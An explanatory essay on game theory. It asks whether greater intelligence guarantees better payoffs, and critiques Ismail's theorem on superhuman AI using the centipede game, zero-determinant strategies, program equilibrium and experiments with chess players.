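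Potential games include every symmetric game with two actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, as well as standard models of price competition and public goods. The 2010 paper adds a simple model of an arms race between two countries. But the guarantee depends on whom the player copies. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, imagines Alice, who sets her firm's output of apple juice by copying Bob, who sets the firm's output of orange juice. Each faces a different rival. Copying keeps Alice from falling behind Bob only if the rivals' choices don't affect what each action earns.

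A cleverer player might not gain much even by choosing a game that suits it, such as rock-paper-scissors. *Once Beaten, Never Again* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) describes a more elaborate "copycat" rule, devised by Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz, that nearly matches the opponent's average payoff in symmetric two-player games. The rule works partly by randomizing, so the opponent can't predict its next move.

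The reply is much stronger if the cleverer player can make the game asymmetric, because all these results assume that the imitator can do whatever its opponent does. They don't cover a firm that invents a process its rival can't copy, and the ability to invent such things is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

### Fixed strategies that control the opponent's score

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple player can get ahead of a cleverer one. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, used the most common payoffs in the literature. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They considered players who remember only the last round. Such a player's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible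 outcome of that round.

Suppose Xenia cooperates with probability 3/4 if both players cooperated in the previous round, 1/2 if only her opponent Yusuf did, and 1/4 otherwise. If Yusuf always cooperates, Xenia cooperates in two-thirds of the rounds, and he averages 2 per round. If he always defects, she cooperates in a quarter of the rounds. He gets 5 in those rounds and 1 in the rest, so he again averages 2. Every other strategy gives him the same average, however clever it is. By changing her probabilities, Xenia can fix Yusuf's average anywhere from 1 to 3, but she can't fix her own.

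Press and Dyson showed that any weighted combination of the two players' long-run average payoffs is proportional to a determinant, a number calculated from a square table. One column of the table depends only on Xenia's probabilities, and another contains the chosen combination of payoffs. A determinant is zero if two columns are identical, so if Xenia picks probabilities that make these columns match, the combination of averages is also zero, whatever Yusuf does. Strategies that do this are called "zero-determinant strategies".

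Some of these strategies are extortionate. For example, Xenia can ensure that her gain above 1 (the payoff for mutual defection) is three times Yusuf's. She does this by cooperating with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only she did, 7/26 after only Yusuf did, and never after both defected. If Yusuf always defects, both end up with 1. His best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns him about 1.91 and Xenia about 3.73.

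A better memory doesn't help Yusuf. Press and Dyson proved that for any strategy that uses a longer history, some strategy that remembers only as much as Xenia does gives the same average scores. Being good at learning doesn't help him either. In their simulations, a player who kept making small changes to improve his own score always ended up cooperating fully, which gave Xenia the most she could get. Yusuf might refuse and accept 1, hoping that she will offer better terms, but if she has fixed her strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", he only loses money by refusing.

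An extortioner does badly against some very simple opponents. Tit-for-tat makes the two players' averages equal, so under Xenia's three-to-one rule both must average 1. Two extortioners also get 1 each. *The Art of War* cites work by Adami and Hintze, who found that zero-determinant strategies generally don't last in evolving populations, though they can succeed if players can recognize whom they are facing and adjust. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well across all the conditions.

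People sometimes give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computers that used either extortionate strategies or generous ones, which encourage cooperation on better terms. Extortion earned the computer more than generosity did when the games were long enough and the volunteers knew their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate players ended up averaging more than they would have from mutual cooperation. This fits Press and Dyson's remark about lunch, since there is little point in teaching a lesson to a program that won't change.

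McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, extended this kind of control to games whose payoffs change over time. They trained a program, the "enforcer", to keep both players' payoffs equal without its opponents' cooperation. After facing 100 random opponents in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, it had learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. A selfish learner learns to defect all the time against most fixed strategies. But when it faces one that keeps payoffs equal, it can raise its own payoff only by raising the other player's, so it soon learns to cooperate. In some games, no strategy can enforce the chosen relationship between payoffs exactly, but in one of these the enforcer's best attempt still led a selfish opponent to the outcome that was best for both.

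Control therefore helps when the other player is trying, and able, to improve its own score. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) attributes the resulting cooperation to the opponent's learning rather than its rationality. A cleverer player can use these strategies itself, as Press and Dyson's Xenia does because she knows the mathematics. But once she has chosen her four probabilities, she can pick each move by rolling dice, and an opponent who copies her last move takes away her advantage.

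### How much larger does a machine have to be?

Elchanan Ben-Porath's working paper *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991) measures the value of complexity directly, by having a small machine play a larger one. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published it in 1993. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state determines its next move, and the opponent's move then determines which state comes next. A machine with one state plays the same move forever, while tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs two states.

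Suppose two players repeat a zero-sum game forever, each using a machine to play. One can choose any machine with *n* states, and the other any machine with *Q*(*n*) states, where *Q*(*n*) is at least *n*. Both can choose at random. Ben-Porath proved that if ln *Q*(*n*)/*n* tends to zero as *n* grows, the average payoff per round tends to the value of the game played once, so the larger machine's advantage disappears. This condition holds if *Q*(*n*) is polynomial, such as *n*¹⁰, but not if it is exponential, such as 2ⁿ.

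The reason is easier to see in matching pennies, where both players show their coins at once. The smaller player secretly tosses a coin *n* times and builds the results into an automaton with *n* states, which repeats them forever. A person playing against it would write down the first *n* moves and then predict all the rest. But an automaton that does this needs a separate state for each of the 2ⁿ possible records. With far fewer states, it can do well against only a tiny fraction of the sequences the smaller player might have tossed.

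With enough states, the larger machine can win almost every round. Makarov (2020) studied the same game under another name in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*. He proved that a machine whose number of states is 2ⁿ times some polynomial in *n* can beat every *n*-state machine in all but finitely many rounds. He also proved that, for large *n*, no machine with substantially fewer than 2ⁿ states can do this. His machine works through a long list of guesses about how its opponent behaves after losing, using each one until it loses a round.

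For *n* = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, but this gives the smaller player little protection, because a notebook with room for 100 zeros and ones also has about 10³⁰ possible contents. By this measure, anyone using such a notebook is a machine of that size. A player who repeats the same 100 coin tosses will lose to a real computer as soon as it detects the pattern. Tossing a new coin every round is a much better defence, and no amount of memory can overcome it.

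The theorem also assumes that each player can consider every machine up to the size limit. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing it. In matching pennies, a good strategy is easy to choose because equal mixing is easy to find. A cleverer player who could choose the game would pick one like no-limit poker, where a safe strategy exists but the weaker player is very unlikely to find it.

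### When ability lowers a player's payoff

Sometimes both players do better if neither is too capable. If two players know that they will repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round. They therefore have none in round 99 either, and so on back to the start. Ben-Porath cites Abraham Neyman's result that cooperation becomes possible if the players' strategies can't exceed some level of complexity, even a very high one. Roughly, a player whose strategy is too simple to keep track of when the game will end can't plan to defect just before it does.

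Ability can also hurt one player alone. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the version Duersch and colleagues use, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1.

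If neither driver knows what the other will do, one equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability, which gives each an average of 2. Suppose instead that the first driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The second driver can crash and get 0 or swerve and get 1, so a sensible driver swerves, and the first driver gets 4. The second driver gets 1 because they can see what has happened, work out what it means and act on it. If everyone had known beforehand that the second driver could never swerve, the second driver would have been the one to get 4.

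This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where announcing a move first never helps. In chicken it helps because both drivers want to avoid a crash. Xenia's lunch break works the same way as throwing away the steering wheel. Yusuf gives in only because he believes, or learns, that nothing he does will change her strategy.

A cleverer driver could throw the steering wheel out first, and speed or foresight might well help with that. But the commitment works only if the other driver believes it, and people may suspect that a very resourceful opponent can still steer. If both drivers commit at the same moment, both get 0. The cleverer driver could also refuse to play, if that is an option.

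Being known to have more information can also hurt a player. George Akerlof's article on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), gives the classic explanation. Suppose a car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 12 to the buyer and 10 to the seller, and a bad one is worth 4 to the buyer and 2 to the seller. If neither can tell which it is, the car is worth 8 on average to the buyer and 6 to the seller. They can agree on a price of 7, and each gains 1 on average.

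Now suppose the seller can tell good cars from bad ones and the buyer knows this. At a price of 7, the seller would offer only bad cars. To get a good one, the buyer would have to pay at least 10, but at that price the seller would offer bad ones too, and the average car is worth only 8 to the buyer. So only bad cars are sold, at a price of about 3. The seller gains 1 in half of the cases, for an average of 0.5, which is half the profit the seller made before being able to tell the cars apart.

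The seller's expertise is valuable as long as it stays secret. If the buyer believes that the seller is as ignorant as before and offers 7, the seller can keep the good cars and sell the bad ones at a profit of 5, for an average gain of 2.5 across all cars. A seller whose expertise is public can pay for an inspection that the buyer trusts. Good cars then sell for about 11 and bad ones for about 3, and the seller gains 1 on each, minus the cost of the inspection, which is no better than when neither side knew which cars were good.

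So a cleverer player who can choose the game would choose one in which nobody realizes how much it knows. But when the seller hides what it knows, the buyers lose 1.5 per offer on average, and they can stop offering 7 once they notice.

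## Does a theorem about cooperation rule out a machine that is superhuman in every game?

The driver who can still swerve and the seller who knows which cars are bad are both worse off for their ability or knowledge, because the players in these games can gain or lose together. Ismail, the political economist who questioned what "superhuman" means in such games, has tried to prove more generally that four assumptions about a human and a machine can't all be true. His theorem implies that if three of them hold for the human, no machine can be superhuman in every game.

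He starts from the view that a general AI must outdo people in general-sum games as well as zero-sum ones. In King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), he points out that most economic and social interactions aren't zero-sum. The requirement is reasonable, since an AI that excelled at chess but failed at every negotiation would lack much of what people use intelligence for. But both sides can do well in a general-sum game, so "outdoing people" needs a definition, and the theorem depends heavily on the one he chose.

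*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (Ismail, 2022) gives a full account of the theorem. That text is a November 2023 revision of a September 2022 preprint. Ismail (2024) then presented the theorem under the same title in the journal *Mathematical Social Sciences*.

### The centipede game

The proof uses a game that Robert Rosenthal introduced. *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) explains that it normally has over 100 turns, so that a diagram of it looks like a centipede. Two players take turns, and whoever has the turn either stops the game or continues. Each decision to continue adds to the players' combined payoff, but gives the other player the chance to stop next. With six turns, or nodes, the payoffs in Ismail's version are:

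| Where the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at node 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second player stops at node 2 | 1 | 4 |
| First player stops at node 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second player stops at node 4 | 3 | 6 |
| First player stops at node 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Second player stops at node 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 7 |

By backward induction, the first player stops at once. At node 6 the second player gets 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing, and so stops. The first player expects this and so stops at node 5, getting 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies at every earlier node, so the players get 2 and 1, when they could have had 8 and 7.

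People rarely play this way. Economists have run many experiments since Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published theirs in 1992, including some with chess players. Krockow, Colman and Pulford covered nearly all of them in a 2016 review, which Ismail draws on. People overwhelmingly continue at their first opportunity when the combined payoff grows, and they stop later in longer games. They mostly stop at the first opportunity if the combined payoff stays constant. In games where the combined payoff grows steadily, as in the table, the lowest average stopping point was 40% of the way through.

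At any node before the last, a player who continues loses 1 if the other stops next, but gains at least 2 if the other continues. Continuing is therefore worthwhile if the other player will continue with a probability above 1/3. Since most people do continue, the best response to a typical partner is to continue too, at least early in the game. A player who followed the theory and stopped at once would earn less.

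### What counts as superhuman

Ismail has the human and the machine play a game twice, swapping roles, and allows them to repeat the pair of games any number of times. He calls this a repeated contest. One player outperforms the other if its expected total is strictly higher, however many times they repeat the contest. A machine is superhuman if it passes a test with three parts:

1. In at least one game, the machine outperforms the human.
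2. In no game does the human outperform the machine.
3. In every game, there is some human strategy against which the machine earns at least as much as people earn on average when they play one another.

In a zero-sum game the first two parts would be enough. He added the third to exclude a machine that avoids falling behind by keeping both players' payoffs low, such as one that always stops at node 1. For this part, the 2022 version required that experts in the game not judge the machine's strategy to be below average.

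The first of the four assumptions is that such a machine exists. The second, access, is that the human knows the machine's strategy. The third, rationality, is that the human plays a best response to that strategy in every game. The fourth, strategic unpredictability, is that the human is free to act differently from whatever the machine predicts. Ismail originally called this assumption "Freedom of the Mind" and explained it as a ban on digitally cloning the human's brain. He considers it mild because a person who can read the machine's prediction can always do something else.

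The policy advice he drew from the theorem changed between versions. In 2022 he recommended strictly regulating digital copies of the brain and making research on superhuman AI widely, if not publicly, accessible. In 2023 he recommended controlling access to some kinds of human data and letting selected researchers see the research. The abstract of the 2024 article contains no policy advice and uses the name "Machine Strategy" for the second assumption.

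### The proof

Suppose that all four assumptions hold, and that the human and the machine play a long centipede game.

If the machine expects both sides to play a best response at every node, backward induction makes it stop at once. As the first player it then earns 2, which is less than people earn on average, so it fails the third part of the test.

The machine might instead continue at node 1 occasionally. In a game with *m* nodes, the first player can earn at most *m* + 2. A machine that stops at node 1 more than three-quarters of the time averages less than 2 × 0.75 + (*m* + 2) × 0.25, which is 2 + 0.25*m*. In a long enough game, this is also less than people earn, so a superhuman machine has to continue at node 1 at least a quarter of the time.

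The human now reads the machine's strategy and chooses a best response to it. The machine can't also be playing a best response to the human, because then the game would end at once. According to the proof, the human must earn more than the machine in both roles, since the player who stops always gets more than the other. The human therefore outperforms the machine, which contradicts the second part of the test.

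Suppose a machine always continues in the six-node game. When the human plays first, the human does best by continuing to the end, and earns 8 while the machine earns 7. When the human plays second, the human does best by stopping at node 6, and earns 8 while the machine earns 5. Across both roles, the human earns 16 and the machine earns 12.

Ismail also claims that any three of the assumptions are consistent. Without access, the human may guess the machine's strategy wrongly. Without rationality, the human may know the strategy and still choose badly. Without unpredictability, the machine might foresee the human's choice and respond to it. If the machine isn't superhuman, nothing restricts how it plays, so no contradiction arises. These remarks explain why the proof would no longer work, but they don't show that the remaining assumptions are consistent. That would take an example of a machine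 that passes the test in every game, which Ismail doesn't give.

### Gaps in the argument

There seems to be no published reply to the theorem, but anyone can check its steps against the payoffs.

The 2023 version wrongly states that people earn more than 0.8*m* − 0.5 on average, based on the finding that they get at least 40% of the way through the game. In a ten-node game, that point is node 4, where the players get 3 and 6, an average of 4.5, but the formula gives 7.5. It appears to treat 0.4*m* as a count of one player's turns, though the experimenters counted both players' turns. In this game, the average payoff from stopping at a node is the node's number plus a half, so the lower bound should be 0.4*m* + 0.5.

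With that bound, the step about stopping three-quarters of the time needs a game of at least ten nodes, rather than the six given in the 2023 proof. (Changing only the 0.8 in the original formula to 0.4 would raise the minimum to 18.) The theorem needs only one game in which the machine fails, so a longer centipede game would suffice. The 2022 version used a game of ten nodes or more.

Random play is a bigger problem. Suppose the machine continues until its last turn, and then stops with probability 0.6. As the first player, the human can stop at node 5 for 6, or continue to the end and average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. If the human continues, the machine averages 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6. As the second player, the human can stop at node 4 for 6, or plan to stop at node 6 and again average 6.2, which gives the machine an average of 5.6. The human's best response in each role is the option that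 averages 6.2, but the machine still leads by 13.2 to 12.4 over the two roles.

The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that the human's best response determines where the game ends, but a machine that randomizes sometimes stops first. The human could get ahead again by seeing the result of the machine's random draw before moving, but then access would have to mean more than knowing a strategy and its probabilities. Randomizing works for the machine in longer centipede games too.

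The 2023 definition of outperformance has the opposite fault of making the theorem true too easily. It counts the human as outperforming the machine if the human has some strategy that would finish ahead, whether or not the human uses it. A human who stops at the first opportunity in both roles finishes ahead of any machine that ever continues at node 1. Against a machine that always continues, the score is 6 to 2. A machine that never continues at node 1 avoids this, but it earns only 2 as the first player and fails the third part of the test. So no machine can pass, even if the human knows nothing about it and reasons badly. The theorem therefore doesn't need its other three assumptions, and dropping one of them can't make the rest consistent. The 2022 definition avoids this fault by comparing the strategies the players actually use, but it is open to the objection about random play.

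### An ideal human and a relative score

Even with these gaps repaired, the theorem would have little bearing on real people. Ismail compares access to using a chess engine during a game, but his rationality assumption requires more than copying the engine's moves, because the human must play a best response to the machine's strategy in every game. In a two-player zero-sum game, a best response earns at least the game's value for each role, so a human who met both assumptions could never lose a contest to Stockfish. Nobody can calculate a best response to Stockfish, and even the adversary that beat KataGo needed a lot of training.

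So the "human" in the theorem is an ideal reasoner who sees the other side's plan before choosing. King's College London acknowledges in its summary that an AI may outperform people in every game if they can't work out the best action, can't see or understand the machine's strategy, or are predictable. People usually have at least one of these weaknesses against a strong machine.

Either a person or a machine can gain an advantage by reading the other side's strategy. If a person always continued and a machine knew it, the machine would earn 16 and the person 12, so the person would fail the second part of the test.

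The table below gives both players' totals over the two roles of the six-node game.

| Machine's strategy | Human's strategy | Human's total | Machine's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | Best response | 16 | 12 |
| Always continue | Stop at first opportunity | 6 | 2 |
| Stop at first opportunity | Best response | 3 | 3 |
| Continue until its last turn, then stop with probability 0.6 | Best response | 12.4 | 13.2 |

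In the first two rows the human leads by 4, so the second part of the test treats the two results alike, though both players earn 10 more in the first. The machine in the third row isn't outperformed, but it earns a quarter of what the machine in the first row earns. A player who cares about its own payoff would rather lose 16–12 than tie 3–3. Comparing totals also assumes that both players' payoffs are in the same units. This is reasonable for money, but if payoffs measure how much each player likes an outcome, doubling one player's numbers can change who is ahead without changing what either player should do.

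A fairer test would compare the machine's earnings with what the best human would earn in its place against the same opponent. Yudkowsky's instrumental efficiency is a comparison of this kind. A machine could pass this test in the centipede game while earning less than its opponent, so the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is superhuman in this sense.

The human's lead also matters less in a long contest. Suppose the machine continues until the human first stops a game, and from then on always stops at the first opportunity. The human's best response is to cooperate until the last game and stop at its last node. Each player gets 15 from every earlier pair of games, and the human finishes 4 ahead, however many times they repeat the contest. By Ismail's definition the human has still outperformed the machine, but Duersch and colleagues would call a player "essentially unbeatable" if its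 opponent's lead stayed this small.

### When both sides can read each other

The theorem assumes that only the human can read the other player's strategy. If the machine can also read the human's, it no longer has to choose between cooperating and keeping its score level with the human's.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a computer program that chooses the player's strategy. Each program can read the other's text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both submit it, both cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier each gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium of the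 game of choosing programs, even though the players meet only once.

The same device works in the centipede game. Each side submits a program that always continues if the other program is identical and otherwise stops at the first opportunity. Each side then earns 15 over the two roles, which is the most both can earn. Anyone who submits a different program earns at most 3. Neither side outperforms the other, but both do far better than the people in the experiments who stopped 40% of the way through.

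Tennenholtz proved a general version for any number of players. If the players' strategies can produce an outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure when the others try to minimize it, then some set of programs leads to that outcome in equilibrium. Each program plays its part if all the others match it. If one differs, the rest punish the player who submitted it. The idea resembles an older result about repeated games, where players can punish a betrayal in later rounds. Readable programs make the threat possible in a single game. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the basic idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

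The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on which programs to submit. Comparing texts is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for such reasons. They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, so two opponents that act alike are treated alike even if their code differs.

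Real AI systems may be able to inspect each other in some settings but not in others. Where they can, being open to inspection can help a player by letting it make promises that others can check. In Ismail's set-up, being open to inspection can only hurt the machine, because it has to reveal its strategy and can't make that strategy depend on the human's.

### Doing better than Nash equilibrium

*One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2019) had already proposed a different way to judge play in general-sum games. Suppose the players agree on a strategy for each of them, but nothing enforces the agreement. Each player judges the agreement by the worst payoff they could get from keeping to it if the others either kept to it too or switched to strategies that gave those others higher payoffs. They ignore the possibility that someone will accept a loss just to hurt them. An agreement is an "optimin"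 point if no other agreement would improve one player's worst case without making another's worse.

His example is a game in which two players choose at the same time. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 and 100 | 100 and 105 | 0 and 0 |
| Middle | 105 and 100 | 95 and 95 | 0 and 210 |
| Bottom | 0 and 0 | 210 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

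The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives each player 5. The optimin point is Top and Left. The column player would gain 5 by switching from Left to Centre, but the row player would still get 100. A switch to Right would leave the row player with nothing, but it would also cost the column player 100. By this reasoning, each player can count on 100.

*Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) says that a set of strategies achieves super-Nash performance if every player gets more than in a Nash equilibrium, and would still get more if another player made a profitable switch. According to the paper, experiments suggest that people do this in a variety of games where cooperation is beneficial. The published article, *Super-Nash Performance* (2025), proves that for every Nash equilibrium there is an optimin point that does at least as well by the paper's standard. In two-player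 zero-sum games, optimin adds nothing because it coincides with Nash equilibrium.

In King's College London's *New research could reshape our understanding of AI* (2025), Ismail says optimin improves on Nash equilibrium as much as Nash equilibrium improved on earlier ideas. That seems too strong, because optimin's guarantee depends on what the other player expects. Suppose the column player in the table suspects that the row player plans to switch from Top to Middle, which would give the row player 105. The column player's best response to Middle is Right, which would give the column player 210. If the suspicion is wrong and the row player keeps to Top, both get 0. An optimin point therefore protects a player only from an opponent who trusts the agreement and departs from it for profit, whereas a minimax strategy in a zero-sum game works whatever the opponent believes.

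Always continuing achieves super-Nash performance on the benchmark, although the machine that plays this way loses 16–12 and fails the test for being superhuman. If both players in the six-node centipede agree to continue throughout, they get 8 and 7. The first player can't gain by switching, so the second is sure of 7. The second player can gain by stopping at node 6, which leaves the first with 5, but no profitable switch by the second player, even a random one, brings the first player's average below 4. All these payoffs are well above the 2 and 1 that the players get in Nash equilibrium.

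## Do generally intelligent players, human or machine, play near-optimally?

People are the only general intelligences with a long record of playing games, and general-purpose AI models have a short one. Neither record supports the idea that general intelligence alone leads to near-optimal play. More intelligent people tend to play somewhat better, but even world-class experts often fail to transfer their skill from one game to another. General-purpose models have improved very quickly since 2025, but they still seem far behind specialist engines at chess when they play unaided.

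### Intelligence and chess skill

Intelligence is only weakly related to chess skill, which suggests that it isn't enough on its own to find good moves. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies that had measured both in a total of 1,779 people. The average correlation was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow bell curves, then in a random pair of people from such a sample, the one with the higher cognitive test score will be the better chess player about 58% of the time.

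Chess skill correlated almost equally with four abilities: solving unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. Numerical tests predicted chess skill fairly well (0.35) and spatial tests poorly (0.13), although chess looks like a spatial game. For full IQ tests the correlation was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. But that figure comes from just six results, and it was pulled down by a group of elite young players in which the higher scorers were the weaker players. Without that group, the correlation is also 0.24.

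Ability seemed to matter less among better players. The correlation between chess skill and solving unfamiliar problems was 0.32 for unranked players and 0.14 for ranked ones. This fits the psychologist Anders Ericsson's argument that experts' acquired skills gradually take over from general ability. The ranked players were also unusually similar in strength, which makes any correlation harder to see, but a standard correction for this would raise 0.14 only to about 0.19, so it probably explains only part of the difference. However, all the adults in these studies were ranked and most of the children weren't, and researchers nearly always measured the unranked players' skill with a chess test instead of a rating. Burgoyne and colleagues therefore couldn't separate the effects of skill, age and type of measurement.

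Chess players have above-average IQs, perhaps because clever people are more attracted to the game. The mean was 120.5 in the five studies that reported IQ. The players' scores varied about as much as the general population's, so a narrow range of IQs doesn't explain the weak correlation between intelligence and chess skill.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives a better idea of how close good players come to the best move than a correlation, which only compares people with one another. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, used Stockfish to generate 100 new positions with a single best move each. Five people with Elo ratings from 1700 to 2400 then tried 20 of them. Elo ratings measure strength from results against other rated players. A strong club player has a rating of about 1800, and 2400 is typical of an International Master, the second-highest title in chess.

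The two best scorers found the right move 75% of the time, and the worst found it 40% of the time. Together, the five players found the right move in 57 of 99 attempts. Epoch AI left out one puzzle because a player had accidentally seen the answer. These positions are harder than average, since the generator keeps only those where a simulated player went wrong and drops the obvious captures. Even so, the players had years of practice and spent two minutes or more on each puzzle, and each still missed at least a quarter of the moves.

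### Ability when the opponent matters

Gill and Prowse (2015), in *Cognitive ability, character skills, and learning to play equilibrium*, had people repeatedly play a version of Nagel's guessing game, where the best guess, unlike the answer to a puzzle, depends on what others guess. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess zero. People who scored higher on cognitive ability chose lower numbers, reached equilibrium more often and earned more money.

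Gill and Prowse explained the choices by how many steps of reasoning a player takes. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. More able subjects reasoned at higher levels on average.

According to the 2014 version of the paper, abler subjects moved to higher levels when their opponents were abler too, while less able subjects didn't adjust at all. A best response requires this kind of adjustment. Ability helped people to track the group, and since the group was moving towards zero, tracking it also brought them closer to equilibrium. In a game where the group stayed put, tracking it wouldn't have this effect. Gill and Prowse also found that agreeable and emotionally stable people learned faster, though the effect was smaller than that of ability.

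### Grandmasters in the centipede game

Chess players regularly work out how an opponent would respond to each move, so if any humans reason backward reliably, they should. Economists have tested them on the centipede game, where the backward-induction solution is for the first player to stop immediately.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked chess players play the centipede game against each other. Among the chess players, 69% stopped immediately, compared with about 5% of people in the best-known earlier experiment. Every Grandmaster (the highest title) who had the first move stopped immediately. In a follow-up lab experiment, chess players and students each played ten games against various opponents. The equilibrium outcome was about ten times as common when students faced chess players as when they faced other students, according to the working-paper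 version. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that what people do in this game depends on how rational they are and how rational they think the other player is, with little role for kindness.

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, followed the design of the field experiment as closely as they could and got nearly the opposite result. They recruited 206 players, including 26 Grandmasters, at two large tournaments in the United States. Each player sat in one of two rooms, didn't know who the opponent was, and sent decisions through an experimenter by instant message. The first player could stop at once and take $4, leaving $1 for the second. Otherwise the second player could take $8 and leave $2, then the first could take $16 and leave $4, and so on up to $256 and $64 if nobody stopped. Only 3.9% of first players stopped immediately, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first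 did.

One difference between the studies is that Levitt and colleagues also had each pair play two other games, which might have put people in a different frame of mind. But among pairs who played centipede first, even fewer stopped at once (1.9%). Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating. They often agree to draws when this suits both, and sometimes arrange beforehand to split the prize money 60–40. One Grandmaster, whose game went to the last turn, explained that he would have stopped against an enemy but thought of his anonymous opponent as a friend he could rely on. These cooperative habits are a plausible reason for continuing, but they don't explain why 26 Grandmasters in the earlier study stopped, since they presumably knew the same customs.

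Neither group was simply right, because the best choice depended on what the second player would do. In the American sample, first players who continued earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have had by stopping. Continuing once and then stopping at the next chance earns $16 if the second player continues and $2 if not, so it beats stopping at once unless the second player's chance of stopping is above 6/7, or about 86%. If the second players in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's experiment had stopped as often as the first players did, 69% of the time, someone who continued once would have averaged $6.34. The majority, who followed the theory and stopped at once, got $4. Against a Grandmaster who was certain to stop, the person who continued would have got only $2.

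So a player who stops at once can reason backward or has been told the answer, but one who continues may be able to reason backward too. At the last turn, players don't need to reason about anybody else, yet 37% of the American players who got there gave up $64 of their own money to let the game finish. They may have wanted to reward a generous partner, or they may not have been thinking very hard.

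### A race to 100

Levitt and colleagues included the other two games to avoid this problem. In a race to 100, players take turns adding a number to a running total. Whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10, and the loser gets nothing. The best move doesn't depend on trust, kindness or the opponent's skill.

In one version, players add between 1 and 9, so a player can always answer the opponent's number with one that makes the two sum to 10. A player who brings the total to 90 can therefore win, as can one who reaches 80, 70 and so on down to 10. The second player can always reach 10 and should never lose. In the other version, players add between 1 and 10, so two additions can always sum to 11, and the winning totals are 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 12 and 1. The first player can win by starting with 1.

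A person can learn this in a few minutes, and it is trivial next to chess. In the easier version, 57% of pairs included someone who reached 10 and played perfectly from there. Grandmasters did best, but only half of them solved the game at their first opportunity, and those who missed it mostly kept missing it. In the harder version, only 13% of pairs solved the game from the first move, and in nearly two-thirds neither player controlled the game until the total reached 78 or more. The reasoning is the same in both versions, but the winning totals in the harder one look less tidy because they don't end in zero.

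Practice on the easier version helped with the harder one. About 30% of pairs who played the easier one first had solved the harder one by the time the total reached 12, roughly twice the rate of the other pairs. Playing centipede first seems to have hurt, since only 6% of those pairs solved the harder race on the first move, against 20% of pairs who began with the races. Levitt and colleagues suggest that these pairs had come to see the session as being about cooperation.

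Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them then had the first move in centipede, and all ten continued. Over the whole game, the fifteen continued at about 84% of their opportunities, almost the same rate as players who solved neither race until the very end. Skill at reasoning backward didn't predict stopping, which counts against treating the centipede results in either study as a test of that skill.

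The races cast more doubt on whether people have a general ability to find good moves at all. These players had calculated many moves ahead in chess for years, yet most of them didn't recognize a far simpler problem of the same kind. Levitt and colleagues note that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found decades earlier that chess players have trouble applying their skill in unfamiliar settings, even ones quite close to chess.

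### Penalty kicks and the laboratory

Penalty kicks give soccer players practice in a different part of game theory. The ball travels so fast that the goalkeeper has to pick a side at about the same time as the kicker, so each needs to be unpredictable. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalty kicks from professional matches. Most kickers find one side of the goal easier to hit. The table gives their approximate chance of scoring.

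| | Goalkeeper covers the easier side | Goalkeeper covers the harder side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims for the easier side | 70% | 93% |
| Kicker aims for the harder side | 95% | 58% |

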